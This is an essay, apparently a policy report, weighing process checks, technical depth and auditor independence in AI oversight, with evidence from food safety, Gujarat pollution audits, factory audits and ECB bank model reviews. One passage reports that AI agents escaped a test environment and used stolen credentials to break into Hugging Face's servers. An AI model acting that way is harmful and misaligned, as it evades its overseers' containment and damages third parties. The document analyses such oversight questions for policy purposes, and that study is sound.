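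The evidence from food safety is encouraging but less rigorous. After HACCP began, Salmonella in American meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The combined rate of seven foodborne bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These figures compare rates before and after the rule, without a control group of similar plants that were not subject to it, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that other causes may have contributed. In Massachusetts, toxic emissions fell by 87% in the 1990s, but many New England states without such a law also did better than the national average.

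Certification is harder to study because firms usually volunteer for it. Suppose certified factories have four injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified ones have six. If the certified factories already had four before they applied, certification identified safer factories but did not lower their injury rate.

David Levine and Michael Toffel tried to separate these effects in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). In a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, they matched those that adopted ISO 9001, a widely used quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe. A company might have sought certification because it was about to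 expand, and its later growth would then look like a benefit of the standard.

Another approach is to study firms that had little choice about adopting a system. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. They compared those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it with those that had no system and faced no such demand. Managers in the first group reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but the groups did not differ significantly in other areas. Focusing on firms that adopted a system under customer pressure reduces self-selection, although managers who have gone to the trouble of installing a system may be inclined to report that it worked.

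If safer firms tend to volunteer for audits, inspectors can spend more of their time on the firms that do not, as Coglianese and Lazer suggest. This self-selection makes it harder for researchers to tell whether audits improve safety, but an oversight body can use it to decide where to inspect whether or not the audits made anyone safer.

Planning rules can probably reduce harm, at least when the harm is common and someone counts it. But Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, warn that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the "mainstay" of environmental protection. Their caution is notable because Coglianese has done as much as anyone to develop the idea.

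These studies compare firms that had planning duties or management systems with firms that did not. The larger gap for AI is that they do not compare a regulator that reads plans with one that spends the same money on testing. They therefore support process rules over no rules, but not over technical examination. They also provide little evidence about rare disasters. The National Academies note that the effectiveness of rules against catastrophes is inherently hard to assess because catastrophes are rare even without such rules. American bank supervisors have begun to move away from findings about process alone, amid a dispute over whether process failings predict real trouble.

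### How long the results last

Process checks may still be better value if their results stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that rate a developer would release at least three a year, and an annual examination of one model would miss at least two. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as developers adjust models and the software around them. The committee that approves releases, and its power to stop one, would probably change much less often.

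However, an approval can become outdated, as when staff begin to use the document summariser for ranking. Erpenbach proposes that boards treat major model updates, new suppliers and new connections to other software as reasons to reopen an approval. An auditor could check whether a company has such a rule, then pick a recent update and see whether anyone applied the rule to it.

Technical examination need not be annual. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Audit reports would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and a conclusion would lapse when one of its assumptions stopped being true. If a developer replaced the filter that an auditor had tested, for instance, customers could no longer rely on the old result.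 These measures would remove some of the advantage of process checks, but somebody would have to build and pay for the monitoring.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, follows the planning approach closely. Published in December 2023, it requires an organisation to have an "AI management system" that includes an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a way of correcting problems. The organisation can hire an outside certifier to confirm that it meets the standard. The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy or safety of any particular model. The hypothetical lender might well be certified while still multiplying fortnightly pay by 24.

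The EU's AI Act makes similar duties compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and look for new ones after the system goes on sale. Coglianese and Crum treat this as a leading example of management-based regulation, but note that the Act also contains fixed rules, such as bans on certain uses and a requirement about the statistical properties of training data. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents.

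Most providers assess their own conformity with these rules. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough to show conformity, because the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, while the ISO standard starts from the organisation's own objectives. European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, to fit the Act.

The EU has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate, but lets them decide who carries out the work.

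Supporters can fairly say that these rules reach many organisations that no government could examine in depth. But as of December 2026 nobody knows whether the high-risk rules reduce harm, because the duties for uses such as credit scoring and hiring have not yet taken effect.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Perhaps the best reason to rely on process checks is the number of firms an agency must oversee. The US workplace safety agency's rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, and the Environmental Protection Agency's covered more than 15,000. No agency could send a team of chemists to all of them. The number of employers, lenders and public offices that use AI is likely to be much larger.

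Suppose that 30% of firms have one serious defect each, and that an oversight body can afford either light process checks at 50 firms or deep technical examinations at five. A light check catches 20% of the defects present and a deep examination catches 70%. These figures are invented, but they show how the trade-off works:

light checks: 50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3 defects found

deep examinations: 5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 1.05 defects found

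The light checks find nearly three times as many defects, even though each one misses four out of five. The share of firms with a defect doesn't affect this ratio, because it is the same for both methods. A deep examination is 3.5 times as likely to catch a defect, so light checks find more defects whenever they reach more than 3.5 times as many firms. Here they reach ten times as many. Even if complaints led the deep examiners to five firms that all had defects, they would find only 3.5, slightly more than the light checks found without complaints to guide them.

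The result reverses if only five developers exist. Both methods can then cover all of them, and the money saved by checking lightly cannot buy any more coverage:

light checks: 5 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.3 defects found

deep examinations: 5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 1.05 defects found

Only a small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, so an oversight body could plausibly examine them all in depth. This complicates the argument that process checks suit general-purpose AI best, even though safe outputs are hardest to specify for these models. There are too many AI users to examine in the same way, but a regulator can often measure whether their systems work.

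Coverage is less of an advantage when firms share suppliers. If 40 of the 50 firms are lenders that license the same credit model, one deep examination of the supplier could find a defect that affects all 40. It would not find errors the lenders introduced themselves, such as the faulty conversion of fortnightly pay.

The 20% figure is also ambiguous. It might mean that a light check has a one-in-five chance of catching any given defect, in which case a second check would catch some of those the first one missed. Or it might mean that only a fifth of defects leave signs in the records, and then the oversight body could repeat its light checks every month and never find the rest.

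Light checks can also produce more false assurances than deep examinations. Of the 50 firms that receive light checks, 15 have a serious defect, and the checks identify three of those firms. If the oversight body gives the other 47 firms a favourable result, it issues 12 false assurances. The five deep examinations would produce an average of 0.45 false assurances, and the remaining 45 firms would have no certificate to show their customers.

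## The case that independence and legal power matter more than depth

Supporters of a third view put independence and legal power ahead of technical depth. They argue that a skilled auditor will find or report less than an ordinary one if the firm pays the skilled auditor's fee or can refuse them access. The comparison of light checks with deep examinations assumed that examiners report every defect they find, but an examiner who depends on the firm for the next contract has a reason not to, and one without legal power may never see the defect.

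Their best evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers changed auditors' incentives at random and then measured what happened to pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator.

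On paper, the auditors had technical training, since the rules called for four-person teams with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certification for filing false reports. Yet a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) per audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

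Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put them under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so that the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter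 earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect a check. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (the dust and soot in chimney gases), but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

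The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. Differences in skill between firms cannot explain this gap, so it is strong evidence that the old incentives had kept competent auditors from reporting what they could have measured.

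About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic pollution, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, and the limit was 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

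The regulator's use of its powers probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% when they found a plant at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore exposed the worst polluters to a high risk of severe penalties, but most other plants to very little. This supports the claim that legal power matters as well as independence, although the researchers did not vary the penalties.

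### Re-measurement as part of the reform

The experiment is weaker evidence against technical depth, because the new rules added a lot of technical work. For the back-checks, engineers with sampling equipment repeated the auditors' measurements. The higher fee also meant that auditors could afford to take readings.

An analyst who read only the old audit reports might have noticed that many results fell just under the limit, but could not have ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were spending just enough on pollution control to comply. The researchers could rule it out because the colleges' readings did not cluster in the same way.

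Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package and could not separate the effects of its parts, which they argue depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, and without an adequate fee, nobody could afford to do the work. Two hints about individual parts suggest that auditors responded to the prospect of someone repeating their measurements. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

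Measuring soot is also a standard procedure, and these auditors knew how to do it. Gujarat's main problem was reporting. Independence may achieve much less when the defect is hard to find. American meat inspectors were independent of the plants and had legal power, but could still miss fundamental faults in a plant's safety plan. An independent examiner who did not think to vary the pay schedule would also pass the hypothetical lender.

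### Comparing the effects of training and payment

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) measured factory auditors' skill and independence in the same data. It analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, about 70% of them in China. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed the codes of conduct of the brands they supplied. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

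The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many audits it had already had, because factories tend to fix problems over time. The table shows how the number of recorded violations varied with the auditors and the terms on which they worked.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | −0.55 |
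| Team includes someone who has audited the factory before | −0.28 |
| Longest-serving auditor has seven years at the company instead of two | +0.57 |
| Best-trained auditor has taken one more course in audit skills | +0.14 |
| Team includes someone with a graduate degree | +0.18 (not statistically significant) |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Visit is unannounced | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

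Having the factory pay reduced the count by about as much as four training courses raised it, which is about twice as many courses as the best-trained member of an average team had taken. But five more years of experience made up for that whole reduction. Independence and skill both had modest effects of similar size, so these results do not support the view that independence matters far more.

The kind of skill mattered too. A graduate degree made no clear difference, while the company's courses taught auditors practical skills such as detecting a doctored payroll. The results for payment and experience held up in every alternative sample the researchers tried, but those for training and repeat visits lost statistical significance when the researchers left out each factory's first audit or counted only teams of two or more.

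Nobody repeated these audits as the colleges did in Gujarat, so a higher count might mean that an auditor was stricter, not more accurate. Buyers usually decided who paid. The auditing company said that this decision did not depend on a factory's record, but the researchers could not rule out other differences. The data may also understate the effect of payment, because all the audits came from one company and cannot show what happens when a factory looks for a more lenient company.

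### How expertise can weaken independence

Technical depth and independence can conflict, because the people who understand a complicated product best have often worked for the firms that make it, or would like to work for them. They may also need to spend a long time with one firm to understand its systems.

Short and colleagues suggest two reasons why returning auditors record fewer violations. Auditors who know a factory may keep looking where they found problems last time, and they may come to see things as its managers do. But experience across many factories made auditors stricter, at least for the first several years. An oversight body could therefore try to keep experienced people but rotate them between firms. Several audit managers told the researchers that auditors who already know a site can work faster, so rotation would lose some efficiency.

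Overseers may also go easy on firms that could later hire them. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study of more than 10,000 American patent examiners between 2001 and 2015. About 1,000 of them left to become patent practitioners, and they had granted 10% to 16% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Other researchers found that analysts at credit rating agencies inflated the ratings of companies they went on to work for. These patterns fit the suspicion of leniency toward future employers, but some of the patent examiners may have applied to firms whose inventions they already admired. A similar explanation seems less likely for the credit ratings.

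The evidence on bank examiners is more mixed. American bank supervisors long treated the "revolving door" between government and industry as a benefit. According to a Legal History Blog (2023) summary of a paper by the historian Sean Vanatta, supervisors could recruit competent examiners at low pay because examiners could expect a later career in banking. The examiners then took their knowledge to the banks, which had few well-trained managers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When a senator proposed in 1934 to ban examiners from bank jobs for two years after they left their posts, one examiner testified that this would "ruin the morale of the force". The senator eventually dropped the proposal.

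In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector during booms. Regulators' stints in regulation also became shorter over time, especially among those with more education. This suggests that an agency may find it hardest to keep the people whose technical depth it most needs.

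The same study gives some reason to doubt that regulators trade leniency for jobs. If they did, tough enforcement should put banks off hiring them. But the American public broadcaster PBS explains in its account of the research that banks want people who understand the rules when enforcement is heavy. Regulators might then gain by making the rules more complicated, since this would make their knowledge more valuable. The authors call this "regulatory schooling". It could lead to needlessly complex rules, but it would not make examiners lenient.

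Appointing people from the finance industry to supervisory boards seems to have done little harm in Europe. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, found that 40% of the executives on the boards of national bank supervisors had previously worked in finance. Their appointment generally made no difference to banks' market value, capital or growth. However, banks briefly rose in value when their former employees joined the board directly supervising them, possibly because investors expected favourable treatment.

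The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor, to do more to stop examiners from favouring banks that might hire them. According to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*, the FDIC replied that neither agency had found evidence of such favouritism in a four-year review. The FDIC had nonetheless begun a trial that required departing examiners to disclose their next job. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a concern that an examiner chose not to write down leaves little trace.

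Much of this banking research covers staff movements or senior executive appointments, so it provides less evidence than the patent study about whether an individual examiner goes easy on a future employer. The revolving door is a real risk, but the evidence does not justify keeping everyone with industry experience out of oversight bodies.

### Evaluation on the developer's terms

Outside evaluators of frontier AI models work under conditions that resemble Gujarat's old system in several ways. Developers usually grant them access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. An evaluator who gets a model only days before its release has less time to find faults, and one whose contract excludes the company's internal models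 cannot test those models at all.

Control over publication can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators each examine a model and three find a serious defect. If developers block two of the critical reports, the public sees eight reports, seven of them favourable. The evaluators found serious defects in 30% of cases, but readers would put the rate at 12.5%. Nobody outside the developers knows how often they block or soften a report. Greater technical depth would not correct the distortion, because the evaluators had already found the defects.

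Audited firms pay their auditors in other industries too. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies and auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between them. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain from more demand for audits, though some of these proposals would restrict the co-authors' own funding and careers.

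A government could adapt the Gujarat system by charging developers a levy, assigning accredited evaluators at random and paying a second team to repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test might be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But many of the dangers that evaluators look for can't be measured in standard units, as pollution can. Red-teaming also depends partly on ingenuity, so a second team might find a flaw that the first had honestly missed. If the government paid only when the teams agreed, evaluators might stick to routine tests that were easy to reproduce.

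Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators who aren't working for the developer at the time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs, as they probably would with frontier developers. Cooling-off periods would shrink the pool further. As American bank supervisors argued in 1934, specialists might not take a public job that shuts them out of the industry afterwards unless it pays enough to compensate.

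### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees to tell them which records exist and where to look. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees can safely tell evaluators.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking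 out".

The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that the company said it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In an open letter, the three said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

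The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company has good reason to control what its employees share, since some details of a break-in could help other attackers. But when an evaluator works by agreement with the company, the company writes the rules on what staff may disclose, decides who has broken them and can dismiss those people. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, staff who are unsure what the rules allow may tell evaluators less. A regulator that can compel people to attend interviews, as Britain's competition authority can, depends less on an employer's permission, though it would still need to know whom to interview and what to ask.

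METR's report on the break-in came out in late August, more than a month before the dismissals became public, so any effect on what employees tell evaluators is more likely to appear in later investigations.

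## What European bank supervisors found when they examined the models

Large European banks may use their own risk models to work out how much capital they need, but only with a supervisor's permission. Examiners can go into the bank, inspect a model's data and recompute its results. They can order the bank to correct any fault they find, and withdraw permission to use the model if the bank fails to do so. Few outside evaluators of frontier AI models can do any of this without the developer's consent. Bank supervision is therefore the closest older parallel to an AI regulator that combines technical depth, access and legal power.

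The banks' models are much simpler than frontier AI. A typical one uses figures from a company's accounts, such as its debts and sales growth, and records of past defaults to estimate the chance that the company will default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) report in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters between them, whereas a single large language model has billions. Supervisors can also wait a year and count the defaults, a check that few evaluators of general-purpose models have. The evidence from banks therefore applies more directly to AI with a narrow purpose, such as credit scoring, than to chatbots.

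### How a model sets a bank's capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners instead of from depositors and other lenders, and it absorbs losses. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) gives the example of a bank that borrows $100 from one person and lends it all to another. If the second person doesn't repay, the bank fails because it has no money of its own to cover the loss. Banks generally prefer to use as little capital as they can, partly because tax rules and government guarantees favour debt, so regulators set a minimum.

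The minimum depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Regulators multiply each loan or investment by a percentage called a risk weight, and the total is the bank's risk-weighted assets:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, which gives it a capital ratio of 12.0%. If a supervisor decides that the bank has understated its risks and raises its risk-weighted assets to €106 billion, the ratio falls to 11.3%. The bank is now closer to its required minimum, even though it has not lost money or made new loans.

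Banks can calculate risk weights in two ways. The standard approach gives an unsecured loan to a company with no credit rating a weight of 100%, so at the basic requirement of 8%, a bank must hold €80,000 of capital against a €1 million loan. Under the model-based approach, which the international Basel II agreement introduced in 2007, the weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the chance of default. The median estimate in the German data that Behn and colleagues studied was 0.38%, which gives a weight of about 65% and a capital requirement of €52,000 for the same loan. If the true chance were 0.54%, the bank would need about €61,000.

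A bank can hold less capital by underestimating risk, and the supervisor has to find out whether it has done so. The bank can profit directly from an unnoticed fault in its capital model, whereas an employer that buys a hiring algorithm may only be careless about its faults.

### The ECB's review of approved models

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014 and inherited models that national authorities had approved. After the financial crisis, supervisors had begun to suspect that differences between banks' risk-weighted assets often came from their models rather than their risks. Many models were also so complex that supervisors struggled to judge whether they captured risk correctly.

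In 2016 the ECB began the Targeted Review of Internal Models, the largest project its banking supervisors had undertaken. Between 2017 and 2019, teams drawn mostly from national authorities carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks the ECB supervised directly. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, 161 investigations covered credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. Another 31 covered losses from trading, and eight covered the danger that the other party to a financial contract will default. The teams used the same data requests and inspection methods everywhere, and every credit investigation checked the data behind the model.

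The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the project's final report, reports more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per on-site investigation, although some came from a separate review of general topics. The ECB rated about 30% of the findings as high or very high in severity, based on their actual or potential effect on matters such as the bank's capital, governance or risk control. Severe findings were common in most of the areas the teams examined.

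| What the model estimates | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Chance of default, loans to households and small firms | 67% |
| Loss after a default, loans to households and small firms | 95% |
| Chance of default or loss after a default, loans to larger companies and banks | 96% |
| Possible trading losses | about 60% |

Many of these faults were technical. For loans to households and small firms, every investigation found problems with how the bank had calculated its actual losses from past defaults. Many models also did a poor job of separating riskier borrowers from safer ones. An examiner who read only the bank's policies could not have noticed either problem, though a good validation report might have mentioned them.

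By April 2021 the ECB had issued or was preparing 253 formal decisions, of which 74% contained at least one limitation on the use of a model. A limitation might bar the bank from using the model for some loans, or require it to add a margin to the model's estimates. It takes effect at once and normally stays in force until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has corrected the fault, so the bank can no longer save capital by delaying the correction.

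The ECB estimates that these limitations, together with model changes it approved during the review, raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models it examined by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, this equals €22 billion of capital. The banks' capital ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points, close to the fall in the example above, and by a median of 0.51 points.

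Supervisors had already approved these models, so an examiner who checked only for a valid approval would have found nothing wrong. Yet most of the ECB's decisions restricted the use of a model that a bank was relying on. This is good evidence that a second, deeper examination can find serious faults that remain after a first approval. The ECB still concluded that the banks could keep using their models while they corrected them.

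### How far technical depth explains the findings

The ECB had no comparison group of similar models that examiners checked only by reading policies and records, so nobody knows how many of the 5,800 findings a process check would have produced. It would probably have produced some. In the investigations of counterparty models, validation and governance had the most findings, and all eight investigations had at least one on these topics. The separate review of general topics mostly criticised the organisation and work of banks' internal validation teams, how banks managed changes to models, and how they decided which loans to leave outside the models. An examiner with modest technical skill could have found some of these problems in the records.

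There were also too many credit models for the ECB to examine them all, so it selected those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst, based on evidence such as banks' own validation work and earlier comparisons between banks. The rates in the table therefore probably overstate how common severe faults were among credit models overall. This is less of a concern for trading and counterparty models, because the ECB examined nearly all the approved ones.

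Some findings reflected unclear rules rather than bad modelling. The ECB acknowledges that national authorities had interpreted some requirements differently and that banks had lacked guidance on others. A bank could follow its national supervisor's instructions for years and then receive a finding because the ECB took another view. In other cases, the teams noted departures from draft rules that were not yet in force. Harmonising how the rules were interpreted was one of the project's aims, but changing an interpretation is weaker evidence of technical skill than finding an error that everyone had missed.

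The ECB's orders after these findings depended heavily on how clear the regulations were. Where the regulations were specific, as in the calculation of default rates, the ECB was more likely to order a change to the calculation itself. Where they left banks free to design their own methods, and so defined no correct answer, it often ordered banks to document, analyse or justify their choices better, even though its examiners had full access and considerable expertise. AI regulators may often face this problem because many of the AI Act's requirements are general.

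The €275 billion is also an imperfect measure of what the examiners corrected. It includes the effect of model changes that the ECB approved during the investigations, and 30% of the decisions contained such an approval. But it leaves out the effect of the ECB's binding orders to fix models, which the ECB says it cannot estimate in advance because each bank chooses its own solution. Most of these orders gave the bank at least a year to comply.

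A rise in risk-weighted assets does not prove that a model predicts defaults better. A model might give every borrower a 1% chance of default when half have a 0.5% chance and half have a 3.5% chance, for an average of 2%. If the supervisor orders the bank to double its estimates, the bank will hold capital for about the right number of defaults, but it will still charge safe and risky borrowers as though they were the same. To tell whether the models improved, one would have to compare their new predictions with later defaults. The ECB's headline figures cover findings, decisions and capital, and do not include that comparison.

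### Whether approved models predicted defaults

Behn and colleagues made this comparison for an earlier period, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data adopted the model-based approach, but these banks made about half of the loans.

To get a model approved, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. German supervisors then examined the model itself and delayed approval if it was based on too little data or gave unsatisfactory results. They lacked the staff to examine every model at once, so each bank moved its loans to the new approach in stages.

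This delay made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same company. A company might borrow in the same year from one bank with approval for the relevant model and another still waiting for it. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. But only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed. Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital depended on them. If a bank still waiting for approval put a company's chance of default at 0.50%, a bank with an approved model would typically put it at 0.36% to 0.39%.

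The lower estimates were also wrong. In a 2015 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that approved models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The recession does not explain this well, because the same banks' estimates for loans awaiting approval did not show the same bias, and the approved models kept underpredicting after the economy recovered.

The errors were largest where banks had the most to gain. Under the official formula, a small cut in the estimated risk of a very safe loan saves more capital than the same cut for a risky one. In the quarter of loans that approved models rated safest, banks predicted about six defaults per 10,000 loans, and 53 occurred. In the quarter rated riskiest, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the number predicted. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year. Behn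 and colleagues roughly estimate, with hindsight, that banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans if they had used actual default rates, 76% more than the rules required.

The banks may have known the loans were riskier than they reported. They charged higher interest on loans under approved models than on loans whose models were awaiting approval, even to the same company in the same year. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

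These results are evidence against relying only on a skilled examination before approval, but they do not show that the supervisors misjudged the models. When a bank moved its existing loans to a company onto the new approach, its estimate of the company's risk did not fall significantly. Banks underpredicted risk more for loans they made after the new rules took effect than for those they had made just before. Behn and colleagues suggest that once capital requirements depended on the estimates, banks had less reason to record unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. A model that was as good as on the day of its approval could then give less accurate estimates because its users were entering more favourable information.

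An examiner would catch this only by returning later to compare predictions with results, or by looking at how staff used the model. The rules required the bank itself to check each model against actual defaults every year. Unlike the hypothetical lender with the fortnightly-pay error, the bank may have had a reason to keep a fault in its model.

### Penalties for inaccurate models

Supervisors have a working test for trading models, but the penalty for failing it is weak. A bank estimates how much it could lose from trading, and the supervisor counts how often actual losses exceed the estimate. If they do so too often, the bank must hold up to a third more capital against trading risk and may have to revise its model. The test takes little effort and does not require the supervisor to understand how the model works.

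Sizova collected reports from 17 American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2019. Banks that had underestimated their losses more often were less likely to report switching to a model that would require more capital. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported 35% less risk and underestimated their losses 50% more often. Sizova concludes that the penalties are too weak to make banks improve their models, and suggests that better supervision could help. The sample is small, and the banks reported the data themselves. But if Sizova's interpretation is right, more technical depth would add little here, because supervisors already know which models fail.

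Another response is to rely less on models. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig argue for streamlined rules combined with strong capital standards. A bank with plenty of capital can survive some errors in its models, whether or not an examiner finds them. An AI regulator could similarly limit what a system may decide without a person's approval, although this would give up some of the system's benefits.

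### Surprise inspections in Italy

The best causal evidence on bank inspections comes from Italy and concerns loans rather than models. Banks have a reason to hide bad loans because admitting a loss reduces their capital. Some keep lending to a failing company so that it can make its payments and the loan still looks sound.

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) examines the Bank of Italy's inspections of small mutual banks between 2010 and 2017. Each year the Bank of Italy excluded banks that passed an initial screening, which left about 143 eligible for inspection. A computer ranked these partly by location and organisational structure, and the Bank of Italy had enough staff to inspect only about 77. The researchers compared the inspected banks with the eligible banks that inspectors did not reach. Both groups had to keep sending the supervisor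 regular data, so the comparison shows what inspections add to banks' self-reporting.

A team of about five inspectors arrived without warning and stayed for an average of 66 days. They could read credit applications, papers on collateral and emails between the bank and its borrowers, none of which the bank had to submit in its regular reports. Within the first quarter after an inspection, loans that the bank classed as bad rose by about 3.6%, and the money it set aside for losses on them rose by 3.8%. The inspected banks and the comparison banks had followed similar trends before the visits, so the inspected banks were probably not already getting worse.

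The surprise probably mattered. Passalacqua and colleagues cite research showing that banks moved into safer investments before stress tests, which they know about in advance, and moved back afterwards. Poly Implant Prothèse similarly hid its unapproved gel when it expected auditors.

Inspectors could force a bank to reclassify a loan, so some of the initial increase just reflects their orders. The later effects are more informative. Inspected banks lent about 2.3% less for a time. All of the reduction was in lending to weak companies, and new loans went to healthier ones. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more staff to monitor risk. Detailed examination of loan files thus led banks to change their governance, which suggests that supervisors do not always need to inspect governance directly to improve it.

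The Bank of Italy did not choose the banks entirely at random. It keeps its selection formula secret, and each year it added about seven banks based on other information, such as tips from whistleblowers. Passalacqua and colleagues ran several checks, including a comparison of banks that inspectors visited at different times, and got similar results.

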